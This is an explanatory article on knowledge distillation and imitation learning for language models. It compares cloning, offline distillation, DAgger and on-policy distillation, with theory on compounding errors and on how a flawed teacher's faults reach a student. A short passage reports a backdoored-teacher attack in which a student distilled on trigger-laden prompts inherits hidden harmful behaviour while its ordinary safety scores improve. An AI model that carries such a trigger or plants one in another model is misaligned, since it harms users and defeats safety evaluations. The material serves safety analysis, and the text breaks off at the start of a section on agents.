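# On-Policy and Offline Imitation When the Teacher Model Is Flawed

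## How a student model learns from a teacher

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of another, the teacher. Developers use it to make small, cheap models out of large ones and to combine several specialised models into one. Distillation is a form of imitation learning, an older field in which a robot or a game-playing program learns from an expert's example. Training makes the student behave more like the teacher, so the student may pick up some of the teacher's flaws. Which flaws it picks up depends partly on the method of imitation.

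The methods differ mainly in whose text the student learns from. A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the prompt and the prefix, which is everything written so far, to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. It then samples the next token from those probabilities and adds it to the prefix. A complete response sampled this way is called a rollout. A student can learn from prefixes written by its teacher or by itself, and the teacher may behave well on one kind and badly on the other.

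In the formulas below, $\pi_T$ and $\pi_S$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the prefix before it, including the prompt.

### Four methods and their losses

Behaviour cloning is the simplest method. The teacher answers a set of prompts, the developer stores the answers, and training raises the probability that the student gives to each stored token:

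$$L_{\text{cloning}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_T}\sum_t \log \pi_S(y_t\mid y_{<t})$$

A stored token adds about 0.1 to this loss if the student already gave it probability 0.9, and 4.6 if the student gave it 0.01, so most of the loss comes from tokens the student did not expect. Training a language model this way is usually called supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016) described the method for machine translation: train a teacher, run it over the training set, then train the student on the output.

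Offline distillation keeps the teacher's text but gives the student more to match. At every position the target is the teacher's whole next-token distribution:

$$L_{\text{offline}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_T}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_S(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how close cloning and offline distillation are. Estimating the KL divergence between teacher and student from the single token the teacher wrote, then dropping the part that does not depend on the student, gives the cloning loss. But the student still gets much more information per response from offline distillation. If a teacher would turn to something harmful 2% of the time at a certain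 point, a cloning student sees that turn in about one of every fifty responses that reach the point. An offline-distillation student sees the probability of 0.02 in every such response.

Neither method shows the student its own mistakes. Once deployed, it can make an error that the teacher never made and land in a situation its training did not cover, where further errors become likelier (the next section gives the bounds). Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, as a remedy. Their test problems included steering a car in a racing game. In the first round the teacher acts and a student trains on the record. In each later round the current student acts, the teacher labels every state reached with the action it would have taken there, the new pairs join the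 old ones, and a new student trains on the whole collection:

$$L_{\text{DAgger}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D_1\cup\dots\cup D_n}\big[-\log \pi_S(a\mid s)\big]$$

Here $s$ is a state, $a$ is the teacher's action in it, and $D_i$ is the set of these pairs from round $i$. The logarithmic loss is the choice for language models, but the original algorithm allows other losses. The teacher may also take a fraction of the steps during collection, because early students make mistakes that lead to states a better student would never reach. Ross and colleagues required that fraction to shrink towards zero on average, and found that letting the student take every step after the first round often worked best. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, apply the scheme to language models that use tools. In their version, a state is the history of actions and results,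 an action is a whole turn, and the teacher labels every turn, whichever model took it.

On-policy distillation applies the same idea token by token. The current student writes a response, both models compute their probabilities at each prefix in it, and training narrows the gap. In its most common form the loss is

$$L_{\text{on-policy}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_S}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_S(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)$$

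*On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) develops a general version of on-policy distillation. It treats the sampled text as fixed when computing the update, as does most later work. The student therefore learns what to write after the prefixes it reached, but gets no direct credit for choices that lead to better prefixes.

*On-Policy Distillation*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives the best-known recipe. The student samples a rollout, and the teacher processes it in a single pass and returns the log-probability of each token the student chose. The code subtracts the student's log-probability from the teacher's and uses the difference as that token's reward in an ordinary reinforcement-learning update. If the student gave a token probability 0.40 and the teacher gives it 0.10, the reward is $\ln(0.10/0.40)\approx-1.39$ and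 the token becomes less likely. If the teacher gives it 0.80 instead, the reward is $+0.69$. The update for each token uses only that token's reward and ignores the rewards of later tokens.

Much of the appeal of on-policy distillation is that it can take far less compute than reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab cites results from Alibaba's Qwen3 model team, in which a student scored 74.4% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition after 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation, compared with 67.6% after 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning. Those figures exclude the compute used to produce the teacher.

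Major developers now use on-policy distillation in post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo et al., 2026) lists Qwen3, Xiaomi's MiMo and Zhipu AI's GLM-5 as models trained with it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes it as the primary technique for merging expert models into the final one, and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialists this way. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) says the merged student matches or beats the strongest teacher in most domains. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) notes that the specialists and the student typically start from the same checkpoint. This shared origin seems to help. In *MOPD* (2026), training became unstable when a same-origin mathematics teacher was replaced with a stronger outside model, and one variant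 collapsed at around step 18.

A student also learns safety behaviour from its teacher. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two teachers, an agentic expert for reasoning and tool use and an alignment expert for helpfulness, safety and conversation. The type of task determines which teacher corrects each rollout. When the agentic expert corrects a rollout, the student therefore learns to behave more like that expert, whether or not the expert's behaviour is safe.

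### Offline is not the same as off-policy

| Method | Who writes the text | Who supplies the target | Are the data refreshed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Teacher | Teacher: the token it wrote | No |
| Offline distillation | Teacher | Teacher: its probabilities for all tokens | No |
| DAgger | Teacher in the first round, then mostly the student | Teacher: the action it would have taken | Yes, every round; earlier rounds stay in the dataset |
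| On-policy distillation | Current student | Teacher: its probabilities along the student's text | Yes, throughout training |

*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) distinguishes offline data from off-policy data. Data are offline if the developer collected them in advance and never adds to them, and off-policy if the current student did not write them. Many papers conflate the two properties by calling offline distillation "off-policy distillation".

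Student text collected once and reused is hard to classify as on-policy or offline. Lightning-OPD, for example, samples responses from the initial student, stores the teacher's scores for them, and trains on that fixed set. The data are offline, but they were on-policy when collected and go stale as the student changes. Rescoring the text does not make it fresh, because the prefixes still come from the earlier student. Staleness may do little harm, though, since Song and Zheng report that another system, Semi-OPD, trained on stored student text and did better than fresh rollouts in most of its mathematical tests. So an experiment that finds an advantage for "on-policy" data leaves open whether it helped that the text was fresh or only that some version of the student wrote it.

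### Forward and reverse KL

The offline and on-policy losses above also differ in the order of the two models inside the KL. Over the possible next tokens $v$,

$$\text{forward: } \sum_v \pi_T(v)\log\frac{\pi_T(v)}{\pi_S(v)} \qquad\quad \text{reverse: } \sum_v \pi_S(v)\log\frac{\pi_S(v)}{\pi_T(v)}$$

Forward KL weights each difference between the two models by the teacher's probability, so it penalizes the student for missing outputs the teacher would produce. Reverse KL uses the student's probability as the weight instead, which penalizes the student for producing outputs the teacher would not.

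In a simplified example, each whole response to a borderline request counts as a single choice. The teacher refuses half the time, helps safely nearly half the time, and partly complies 1% of the time, revealing some of what it should have withheld. Two students imitate the teacher imperfectly.

| | Refuse | Half-comply | Help safely | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
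| Student A | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.57 | 0.62 |
| Student B | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.89 |

B is a much better copy of the teacher by forward KL. A scores poorly almost entirely because it rarely gives safe help, which adds $0.49\ln(0.49/0.01)\approx1.91$. A is better by reverse KL, because B half-complies 33 times as often as the teacher, which adds $0.33\ln(0.33/0.01)\approx1.15$. *MiniLLM* (2023) uses reverse KL for a similar reason. Under forward KL, a student too small to match its teacher can put a lot of probability on text the teacher would almost never produce.

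Reverse KL favours students that settle on something the teacher often does, but the score here barely depends on which behaviour that is. A third student with probabilities 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98 has a reverse KL of 0.64, almost the same as A's. If the 0.49 had stood for harmful compliance, a student that complied 98% of the time would also have scored 0.64, so reverse KL is not necessarily the safe choice.

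What a student learns also depends on how it behaves at the start. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) derives the gradient of each loss with respect to a token's logit, the raw score behind its probability. Under forward KL the gradient is $\pi_S(v)-\pi_T(v)$. Under reverse KL it has a factor of $\pi_S(v)$, so it goes to zero for a token the student never produces, however much the teacher favours it. Reverse KL therefore gives some protection against a bad habit of the teacher's that the student has never shown, but it can also stop the student from learning a good one. For this reason, Thinking Machines Lab runs SFT first, so that the student can already produce text like the teacher's.

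All of this concerns students that cannot, or do not yet, match the teacher. An unrestricted student is a different matter. For any two distributions $p$ and $q$,

$$-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}\;\le\;\log\sum_v q(v)=0,$$

because the logarithm is concave, and equality holds only when $p=q$. The order of the two models makes no difference to this. At every prefix that training covers, the lowest possible loss belongs to the student that answers 0.50, 0.01, 0.49, with the half-compliance included. Liu and colleagues make the same point about on-policy distillation, whose optimum is exactly the teacher. Thinking Machines Lab calls its reward "unhackable", since a low KL always means behaviour that is desirable "from the teacher model's point of view". That guarantees fidelity, and says nothing about whether the teacher deserves it.

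*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation* describes an experiment in which learning from a teacher made the student worse. The student was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reinforcement learning had improved at mathematics, and the teacher was the same model from before that improvement. On-policy distillation returned the student almost exactly to its old level. A 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same family lowered the student to about the same level, even though this teacher scored slightly higher than the student. The teacher's higher score did not prevent the decline because the loss does not depend on the teacher's benchmark score.

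If every loss has the same optimum, students trained with different losses can inherit different things from the teacher only because they fall short of that optimum. They fall short because their capacity and training are limited, because they start from a particular initialization, and because training never reaches some prefixes.

### Most comparisons change two things at once

The usual experiment compares SFT on teacher text with on-policy distillation using reverse KL. This changes both who writes the text and the direction of the KL, so it can't show which change produced the result. Each KL direction is usually paired with one source of text for a mathematical reason. Summed over teacher-written text, token-level forward KL equals the forward KL between the two models' distributions over whole responses, and the same holds for reverse KL on student-written text. Zhao, Xin and colleagues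 (2026), in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, point out that at the token level either KL can be used with either text. Student text with forward KL is a valid loss, which they identify with DAgger. Agarwal and colleagues used this combination for their basic on-policy loss in 2023, and *Micius-Flash* (2026) uses a forward-KL version to merge four specialists. Comparing SFT on teacher text with DAgger therefore mostly isolates the effect of who writes the text, and comparing DAgger with on-policy distillation mostly isolates the effect of the KL direction.

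Zhao and colleagues trained students on mathematics with all four combinations of forward or reverse KL and teacher or student text, using Qwen3 teachers of 4 and 8 billion parameters and a 0.6-billion-parameter student. Reverse KL raised average accuracy by 2.45 points over forward KL, and student text raised it by 1.80 points over teacher text, or 3.55 when training ran to 4,096 tokens per response. In those long runs, reverse KL brought the student's entropy, the spread of its next-token probabilities, close to zero, and responses often ran to the length limit. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about entropy. Reverse KL causes most of the narrowing of a student's range that is often attributed to on-policy distillation, while student-written text by itself slightly widened that range.

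Piskorz and colleagues used the same kind of crossed design, with 8-billion-parameter Llama models teaching 1-billion-parameter ones, and found no consistent accuracy advantage for student text. The best accuracy was 72% with student text and 73% with teacher text. Forward KL scored 71–73% under every setting, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%. This conflicts with Zhao and colleagues' finding about which KL direction is better. The teachers' answers here averaged only 94 to 135 tokens, which gave students little opportunity to drift off course, and the learning rates were at least twenty times higher. On longer mathematics problems, student text with reverse KL did better, though each condition was run only once.

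The learning rate is itself a confound. At the lower of two rates, students' scores on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points, but at the higher rate they fell by 11 to 14 points, regardless of who wrote the training text. Showing that on-policy training preserves a student's earlier safety training therefore requires a comparison at matched learning rates.

Piskorz and colleagues ran a small test of whether a student inherits a teacher's trait. They instructed the teacher to reason in Spanish and counted how often the student later answered in Spanish. The student mostly stayed with English when it trained on its own text with reverse KL, but the other three combinations of text source and KL direction produced near-complete transfer. They suggest the likely reason is that the teacher still gives English continuations a fair probability after an English prefix, and reverse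 KL lets the student settle on those continuations. Comparing only the two customary pairings, student text with reverse KL and teacher text with forward KL, would have suggested that using student text prevented the transfer, yet student text with forward KL passed on the trait almost completely. Spanish is a harmless and easily noticed trait, so the result is only suggestive about the transfer of values.

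### Four kinds of teacher flaw

Random slips are errors that a teacher makes only some of the time, as when it refuses a certain request 98% of the time and complies otherwise. A student that copies this teacher exactly will slip at the same rate if it samples its answers, but will never slip if it always picks the most probable one. Access to the teacher during training can help a great deal. Song and Zheng report a theoretical result that, as the task lengthens, a student learning from stored examples may need exponentially many samples, while one that can query the noisy teacher needs only polynomially many. The result assumes conditions that make the clean behaviour identifiable, and in their experiments ordinary on-policy distillation still failed when the noise was high.

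A teacher makes a systematic mistake when it is wrong in the same way every time a situation arises, like a medical model that always gives the wrong dose for one drug. Training on more samples makes the student more confident in the error. Every loss in this section measures distance from the teacher, so matching the teacher's mistake lowers the loss just as matching a correct answer does. Correcting the mistake requires another source of information, such as a test of the outcome or a second teacher.

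A teacher can pass on dispositions that do not appear in the text people normally inspect. Song and Zheng describe an attack with a backdoored teacher, one that behaves harmfully only when a trigger appears in the prompt. A clean student distilled on prompts that included the trigger picked up the triggered behaviour, even as it became better at refusing ordinary harmful requests. The attack required both a compromised teacher and a poisoned set of prompts. Dispositions can also pass through data with no visible connection to them, as a later section discusses.

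The last kind of flaw is poor guidance on text the teacher would not have written, which can occur even when the teacher's own writing is sound. DAgger and on-policy distillation expose the student to this flaw because the teacher guides it on its own output, which cloning and offline distillation never do. Thinking Machines Lab gives an example with a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the answer is zero because they melt. The student treated it as arithmetic. The teacher, which solves the puzzle correctly on its own, gave low probability to the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning, but the wrong final answer drew no penalty because it followed predictably from the preceding text. Song and Zheng also cite evidence from mathematics that a teacher continues a student's text less accurately as the text gets longer. This is a safety concern because a teacher that would have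 refused a harmful request at the outset may give its highest probability to a third paragraph of a harmful answer once the student has written two.

### Measuring a model's values

Experimenters have no direct way to measure what a model values, so they measure its dispositions, the tendencies that show up in its behaviour. The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests a model complies with. Others are the share of harmless requests it refuses and its choices in scenarios where avoiding harm means giving something up, such as points in a game.

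These figures depend on what the grader counts as a successful attack. In the example above, student B has an attack success rate of 33% if half-compliance counts and zero if only full compliance does. The figures also miss rare behaviour. A model that does something harmful on one prompt in a thousand has about an 82% chance of showing no failures on a 200-prompt test. The backdoored student is a worse case, because its score on ordinary harmful prompts improved while it was learning the harmful behaviour. A low attack success rate can also come from lack of ability, since a model that tries to explain how to make a weapon and gets it wrong may pass the same test as one that refuses.

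## What imitation theory proves about compounding errors

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes how one mistake by a cloned student driving a car can lead to many more. A human driver who is braking now was almost always braking a moment ago, so the student learns to predict each action from the previous one. If it brakes once by mistake, it predicts braking as the next action and keeps braking. A language model also predicts from its own earlier output, so one wrong token can make another more likely.

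Imitation theory bounds the total damage from compounding errors. The setting is a task of $H$ steps (the horizon), each with a cost between 0 and 1, and $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost when policy $\pi$ chooses every action. For a language model, each step is a token and each state is a prefix.

### Cloning and the quadratic bound

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that the performance gap between a cloned student and its teacher can grow with the square of the horizon. They assume that the student disagrees with the teacher in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the states the teacher visits, and they assume nothing about its behavior in other states.

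The argument is simplest for a teacher that always takes the same action in a given state. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the chance that the student would choose differently from the teacher in the state the teacher reaches at step $t$, so that the average of the $\varepsilon_t$ is $\varepsilon$. A student that has agreed with the teacher at every step so far is still on the teacher's path. The chance that its first disagreement comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$. From then on the student may be in unfamiliar territory, and in the worst case it pays 1 at each of the remaining $H-t+1$ steps while the teacher would have paid nothing. Adding up the possibilities gives

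$$J(\pi_S)-J(\pi_T)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{H}\varepsilon_t\,(H-t+1)\;\le\;H\sum_{t=1}^{H}\varepsilon_t\;=\;H^2\varepsilon.$$

Suppose a student has a 0.1% chance of slipping at each step of a 100-step task. The chance of at least one slip is $1-0.999^{100}$, or 9.5%. If the student never recovers, step $t$ is bad whenever a slip has happened by then, and the expected number of bad steps is $\sum_t(1-0.999^t)\approx4.9$. If the student recovers immediately, each slip makes only one step bad, and the expected number is 0.1.

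| Steps in the task | Chance of at least one slip | Expected bad steps if it never recovers | Expected bad steps if it recovers at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.055 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 368 | 1 |

For 100 steps the bound $H^2\varepsilon$ is 10, about twice the 4.9 in the table, because it allows for all the slips to come at the first step, whereas here they are spread evenly. Quadratic growth does occur in a sequence-prediction problem from Kääriäinen (2006), cited by Ross and colleagues, where an exact formula gives 4.7 expected mistakes for these numbers. *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2019) also derives a quadratic bound for stochastic teachers by replacing the rate of disagreement with the distance between the two models' action probabilities.

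### DAgger and the linear bound

Ross and colleagues got a better bound by changing two assumptions. They measure the student's error rate, now written $\varepsilon'$, in the states the student itself visits. They also assume that one wrong action adds at most $\mu$ to the total cost if the teacher takes over afterward. This $\mu$ measures recoverability, and it is small when the teacher can easily recover from a mistake.

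The proof uses a series of hybrids in which the student acts for the first $t$ steps and the teacher for the rest. With $t=0$ the teacher does everything, and with $t=H$ the student does. Two neighbouring hybrids differ only in who acts at a single step, in a state the student has reached by itself. At step $t$ the two models disagree with some probability $\varepsilon'_t$, and a disagreement costs at most $\mu$ because the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. Going from the all-teacher hybrid to the all-student one takes $H$ such changes, so

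$$J(\pi_S)-J(\pi_T)\;\le\;\mu\sum_{t=1}^{H}\varepsilon'_t\;=\;\mu H\varepsilon'.$$

In the 100-step example, if the teacher can repair a slip immediately, $\mu=1$ and the bound is 0.1. If the repair takes five steps, the bound is 0.5.

This holds for any student with a low error rate in its own states, and DAgger is a way of training one. DAgger retrains on the data from all rounds so far, which learning theorists call a no-regret method. This means that, averaged over many rounds, its students do almost as well as the best single student chosen with hindsight. If that best student has an average loss of $\varepsilon_N$ over the states from all $N$ rounds, at least one of DAgger's students must have a loss close to $\varepsilon_N$ in its own states. Its extra cost is then at most $\mu H\varepsilon_N$ plus a constant.

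The guarantee needs on the order of $\mu H$ rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, with unlimited samples in each round. With limited samples, it needs about $\mu^2H^2$ rounds. The loss must also be bounded and strongly convex (roughly bowl-shaped), which is not true of a neural network's loss as a function of its weights.

The two bounds also use different error rates, so treating the rates as the same number makes the comparison unfair. Cloning's $\varepsilon$ covers only the teacher's states, while DAgger's $\varepsilon_N$ includes states that the successive students reached through their own mistakes. A student that errs in 0.1% of the teacher's states might err in 1% of this wider set. With $\mu=5$, DAgger's bound would then be 5, no better than the 4.9 bad steps expected of a cloned student that never recovers.

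In the racing-game experiment, the cloned student did not improve with more training laps, because the human's laps were nearly all alike and contained few recoveries. After 15 rounds, DAgger produced a student that never fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned student often got stuck against an obstacle. The teacher, a planning program, always jumped from further back, so it never demonstrated how to get free.

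DAgger helped much less in handwriting recognition, where the student read a word letter by letter and used each predicted letter as an input for the next. The student got 85.5% of characters right with DAgger, compared with 83.6% with ordinary supervised training. Only a small part of the input depended on the student's earlier predictions, so errors had little opportunity to spread.

### When querying the teacher helps

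Cloning's weak guarantee leaves open whether another method could do better. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) asked how well any method could do with $N$ demonstrations. They studied tasks with a finite number of states, $|S|$, where the right action in a state may change from step to step. A student that clones a deterministic teacher falls short of the teacher's expected total reward by at most about $|S|H^2/N$. They proved that no method can improve on this bound across all such tasks, even one that queries the teacher throughout $N$ episodes of the student's own behaviour.

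The proof relies on states the student never reached during training, where it has no data on what the teacher would do or where any action leads. Rajaraman and colleagues constructed a task in which reaching such a state is disastrous, so in the worst case DAgger has no advantage over cloning.

In that worst case, the learner has no way to recover from a mistake. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) summarizes later work by Rajaraman and co-authors showing that querying the teacher can reduce the factor $H^2$ to $\mu H$ in the same kind of task. For 100 steps and $\mu=5$, the factor falls from 10,000 to 500.

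Foster and colleagues also showed that cloning can do much better than the quadratic bound suggests. Their result requires a student that can represent the teacher exactly. It also has to use the same parameters at every step, as the transformers behind language models do, and train with the logarithmic loss, the usual loss for next-token prediction. For a deterministic teacher, $n$ demonstrations and a set $\Pi$ of candidate students, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

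$$J(\pi_S)-J(\pi_T)\;\le\;8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $R$ is the largest total penalty possible on a task. If a response is graded only as pass or fail, $R=1$ and the bound does not depend on response length. If every step can add a penalty of 1, then $R=H$ and the bound grows linearly with the horizon, still without any queries to the teacher.

The logarithmic loss makes this possible because the losses at each step add up to the negative log-probability of the whole demonstration, so minimizing it fits the student to complete rollouts. With enough demonstrations, this limits the chance that the student departs from the teacher anywhere in a rollout, and the limit does not depend on the rollout's length. The chance is the same whether the teacher or the student is acting, since the two follow the same path until they first disagree. The same limit therefore holds when the student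 moves from the teacher's states to its own.

This result is compatible with the quadratic bound, which holds $\varepsilon$ fixed as the task gets longer. Under the new conditions, longer demonstrations contain more evidence about the teacher, so the error rate per step can fall as $H$ rises. Suppose the chance of a slip somewhere in the task stays at 9.5% as the task grows from 100 to 1,000 steps. A student that never recovers then has about 48 bad steps, ten times the earlier 4.9, instead of the 368 in the table.

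Foster and colleagues also proved a lower bound of order $H/n$ that applies even if the student can query the teacher and every mistake is easy to repair ($\mu=1$). So when their conditions hold, DAgger cannot improve on cloning for every problem. If the teacher chooses at random, as language models do when they sample, the error falls only with $1/\sqrt{n}$, and learning a useful policy can take on the order of $H^2$ demonstrations when every step carries a penalty. Querying the teacher does not remove this requirement in general.

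In experiments by Foster and colleagues, the gap between student and teacher did not grow noticeably with the horizon for a simulated walking robot or the Atari game BeamRider. It did grow in a small language task, where a transformer had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order. They attribute this growth to the task, because longer sequences required a more complex student.

Querying the teacher can still help for reasons unrelated to length. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the teacher's first action is very hard to predict but the right correction at the second step is easy to learn. A cloned student has to learn the hard first step, which can take arbitrarily many demonstrations, while a DAgger student needs only a handful of episodes because it can get the first step wrong and learn to correct it.

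The result also depends on whether we count whole labelled rollouts, as Foster and colleagues do, or labelled states. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) counts states and analyses a variant of DAgger that asks the teacher about one randomly chosen state per rollout. If a queried label takes $C$ times as much effort as a state in an ordinary demonstration, the variant has a better guarantee than cloning when $C$ is well below $R/\mu$. For a 100-step task with $R=100$ and $\mu=5$, $R/\mu$ is 20. In 1,000-step simulated robot tasks, the variant matched or beat cloning in several cases with half as many labels.

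This saving matters most when each label takes a lot of work to produce, such as when a person has to supply it. In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores every token of a response in one pass, so labelling only one token would save little.

### Students that cannot represent their teacher

A small student may be unable to represent its large teacher exactly, which theorists call misspecification. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show that misspecification brings back the horizon penalty. They measure the squared Hellinger distance, which ranges from 0, when two models give the same probabilities to whole responses, to 2. If the best available student is at a distance of $\varepsilon^2$ from the teacher and responses are $H$ tokens long, cloning can select a student at a distance of about $\varepsilon^2H$,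 however much data it has. For example, if the best possible distance is 0.0001 and responses are 1,000 tokens long, cloning could select a student at a distance of around 0.1.

Cloning can fail completely if some candidate students give almost no probability to a token the teacher wrote, because the logarithm of that probability then dominates the loss. With access to the teacher's probabilities, Rohatgi and colleagues prevent this failure by mixing a little of the teacher's probability into the student's before taking the logarithm, but the factor of $H$ remains.

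They also prove that any method that trains the student on a sum of per-token losses cannot avoid a factor of order $H$ in the worst case. The proof also covers some interactive methods, including a forerunner of DAgger that trains a separate policy for each step on the states the earlier policies reach. But in the example used in the proof, the best student's distance from the teacher is only $2^{-H}$, so even a hundredfold increase in that distance would be negligible for a 100-token response.

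A method that compares candidate students on whole responses avoids the factor of $H$, but it is impractical to run. Rohatgi and colleagues show that, for a simple class of models and under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can reduce the factor to a constant.

Spencer and colleagues view interaction more favourably because they instead fix an error rate that the student cannot get below and ask how much those errors reduce performance. If the student can reach states that never occur in the teacher's data, only queries to the teacher can prevent the loss from growing quadratically. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, likewise argue that a student bound to make some mistakes has to interact with its environment.

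In a middle case, the teacher's data cover every state the student reaches, though perhaps more thinly. Let $K$ be the largest ratio, across states, of how often the student visits a state to how often the teacher does. Spencer and colleagues show that cloning then does worse than the teacher by at most $K\mu H\varepsilon$ or $H^2\varepsilon$, whichever is smaller. With $K=5$ and $\mu=1$, the bound in the 100-step example falls from 10 to 0.5. They also give a method that removes the factor $K$ by using a simulator and the stored demonstrations, with no further queries.

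This case suggests that a teacher that sometimes makes mistakes and then corrects them could be better to clone than a flawless one, because its data include recoveries. But the teacher would have to recover reliably, since the student would copy its mistakes too.

### The teacher's own faults

Like the training losses, all these bounds concern only the gap between student and teacher, here $J(\pi_S)-J(\pi_T)$. Foster and colleagues state that their teacher is an arbitrary policy that need not be optimal.

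If the teacher sometimes gives harmful responses, a student that imitates it accurately enough must do so too. Rohatgi and colleagues use the fact that, across all ways of scoring whole responses from 0 to 1, the largest possible difference between the teacher's and the student's average scores equals the total variation distance between the two models. If harmful responses score 1 and all others score 0, the average score is the rate of harmful responses. So if the teacher gives harmful responses 5% of the time and the distance is 0.01, the student must give them between 4% and 6% of the time. Better imitation narrows that range towards 5%.

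The terms "error" and "recovery" can be misleading when the teacher is flawed. Every departure from the teacher counts toward $\varepsilon$, including a refusal where the teacher would have caused harm. A low $\mu$ means that the teacher can get back to its usual standard after a student's mistake. If that standard is harmful, DAgger teaches the student to return to harmful behaviour whenever it strays.

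Whether a fault shows up in the student also depends on how the student chooses its tokens. Suppose one teacher gives a wrong answer to any question 2% of the time, at random. Another is always wrong on a particular 2% of questions and always right on the rest. Each teacher has a student that copies its probabilities exactly, and each answer is a single choice. Under greedy decoding, a student always picks the most probable option.

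| Teacher's fault | Teacher's error rate | Student's error rate when sampling | Student's error rate under greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| Systematic mistakes | 2% | 2% | 2% |

A student that samples its answers, with a 2% chance of a slip on each question, has an 87% chance of giving at least one wrong answer over 100 questions. Systematic mistakes remain whether the student samples or always picks its most probable answer, because in those cases the most probable answer is wrong.

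More training data can also reduce the effect of a teacher's random mistakes. If the teacher gets a question wrong 20% of the time, a student that learns from one example has a 20% chance of learning the wrong answer. If the student learns the majority answer from eleven examples, the chance falls to about 1.2%. More data doesn't help with a systematic mistake, because all eleven examples contain the same wrong answer.

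Greedy decoding can also make a random fault worse. A teacher that complies with a harmful request 55% of the time produces a greedy student that always complies. Even a teacher that usually refuses may be unsafe to copy, because decoding selects one token at a time rather than a whole behaviour. Suppose the teacher refuses 60% of the time, divided equally among three different opening words, and complies 40% of the time, always with the same opening word. The compliant opening then has a probability of 40%, against 20% for each refusal, so a greedy student will start to comply every time.

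### Acts that cannot be undone

Recoverability requires that the teacher can repair the damage after a mistake. The teacher can't do this if the student has deleted the only copy of a database or published instructions for a weapon. We can model such an act by assigning a cost of 1 to every remaining step. At the first step of a 100-step task, the total cost is 100, so $\mu=H=100$. DAgger's bound is then $100\times100\times0.001=10$, the same as cloning's. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that training on the student's own states gives no better guarantee when $\mu$ is this large. Mistakes in their racing game were much easier to recover from, because the game put the kart back in the middle of the track after every fall.

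If the student's first mistake is the harmful act itself, advice about what to do next can't prevent it. A student with a 0.1% chance of the act at each step has a 9.5% chance of committing it within 100 steps, regardless of how it was trained. Keeping the 100-step chance below 1% requires a per-step chance of about 0.01%.

Because $\mu$ is the maximum over all states and actions, a single irreversible act makes it large even if every other mistake does little harm. DAgger may still help when a smaller, repairable mistake comes before the irreversible act. Suppose a student takes a wrong turn in 1% of rollouts and, if trained by behavior cloning, always does something irreversible afterward. If DAgger teaches it to turn back nine times out of ten, the rate of irreversible harm falls to 0.1%. This depends on the teacher giving good advice after a wrong turn it would not have taken itself.

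The teacher can also step in before the student does damage. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *How to Guide Your Learner*, note that recoverability often fails in risk-sensitive environments, and propose AdapMen, a method that does not rely on it. During training, the teacher takes control whenever the student's next action would cost at least a threshold $p$ more than the teacher's. If this happens in a fraction $q$ of steps, the trained student's extra cost is at most $pH+q\varepsilon H^2$. With $p=0.001$ and $q=0.05$, the bound for the 100-step example is 0.6 instead of 10. But the rule compares the student's action with the teacher's, so a teacher that would take the same harmful action never steps in to prevent it.

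## DAgger applied to language-model agents

In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li and colleagues used DAgger to train agents that fix bugs in real software projects. The agent reads a bug report, searches the code, edits files and submits a patch, which succeeds if it passes the project's tests. Each turn consists of reasoning and a command, such as opening a file or running a test. The agent has up to 100 turns, so an early mistake can affect many later turns.

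### How teacher and student share a task

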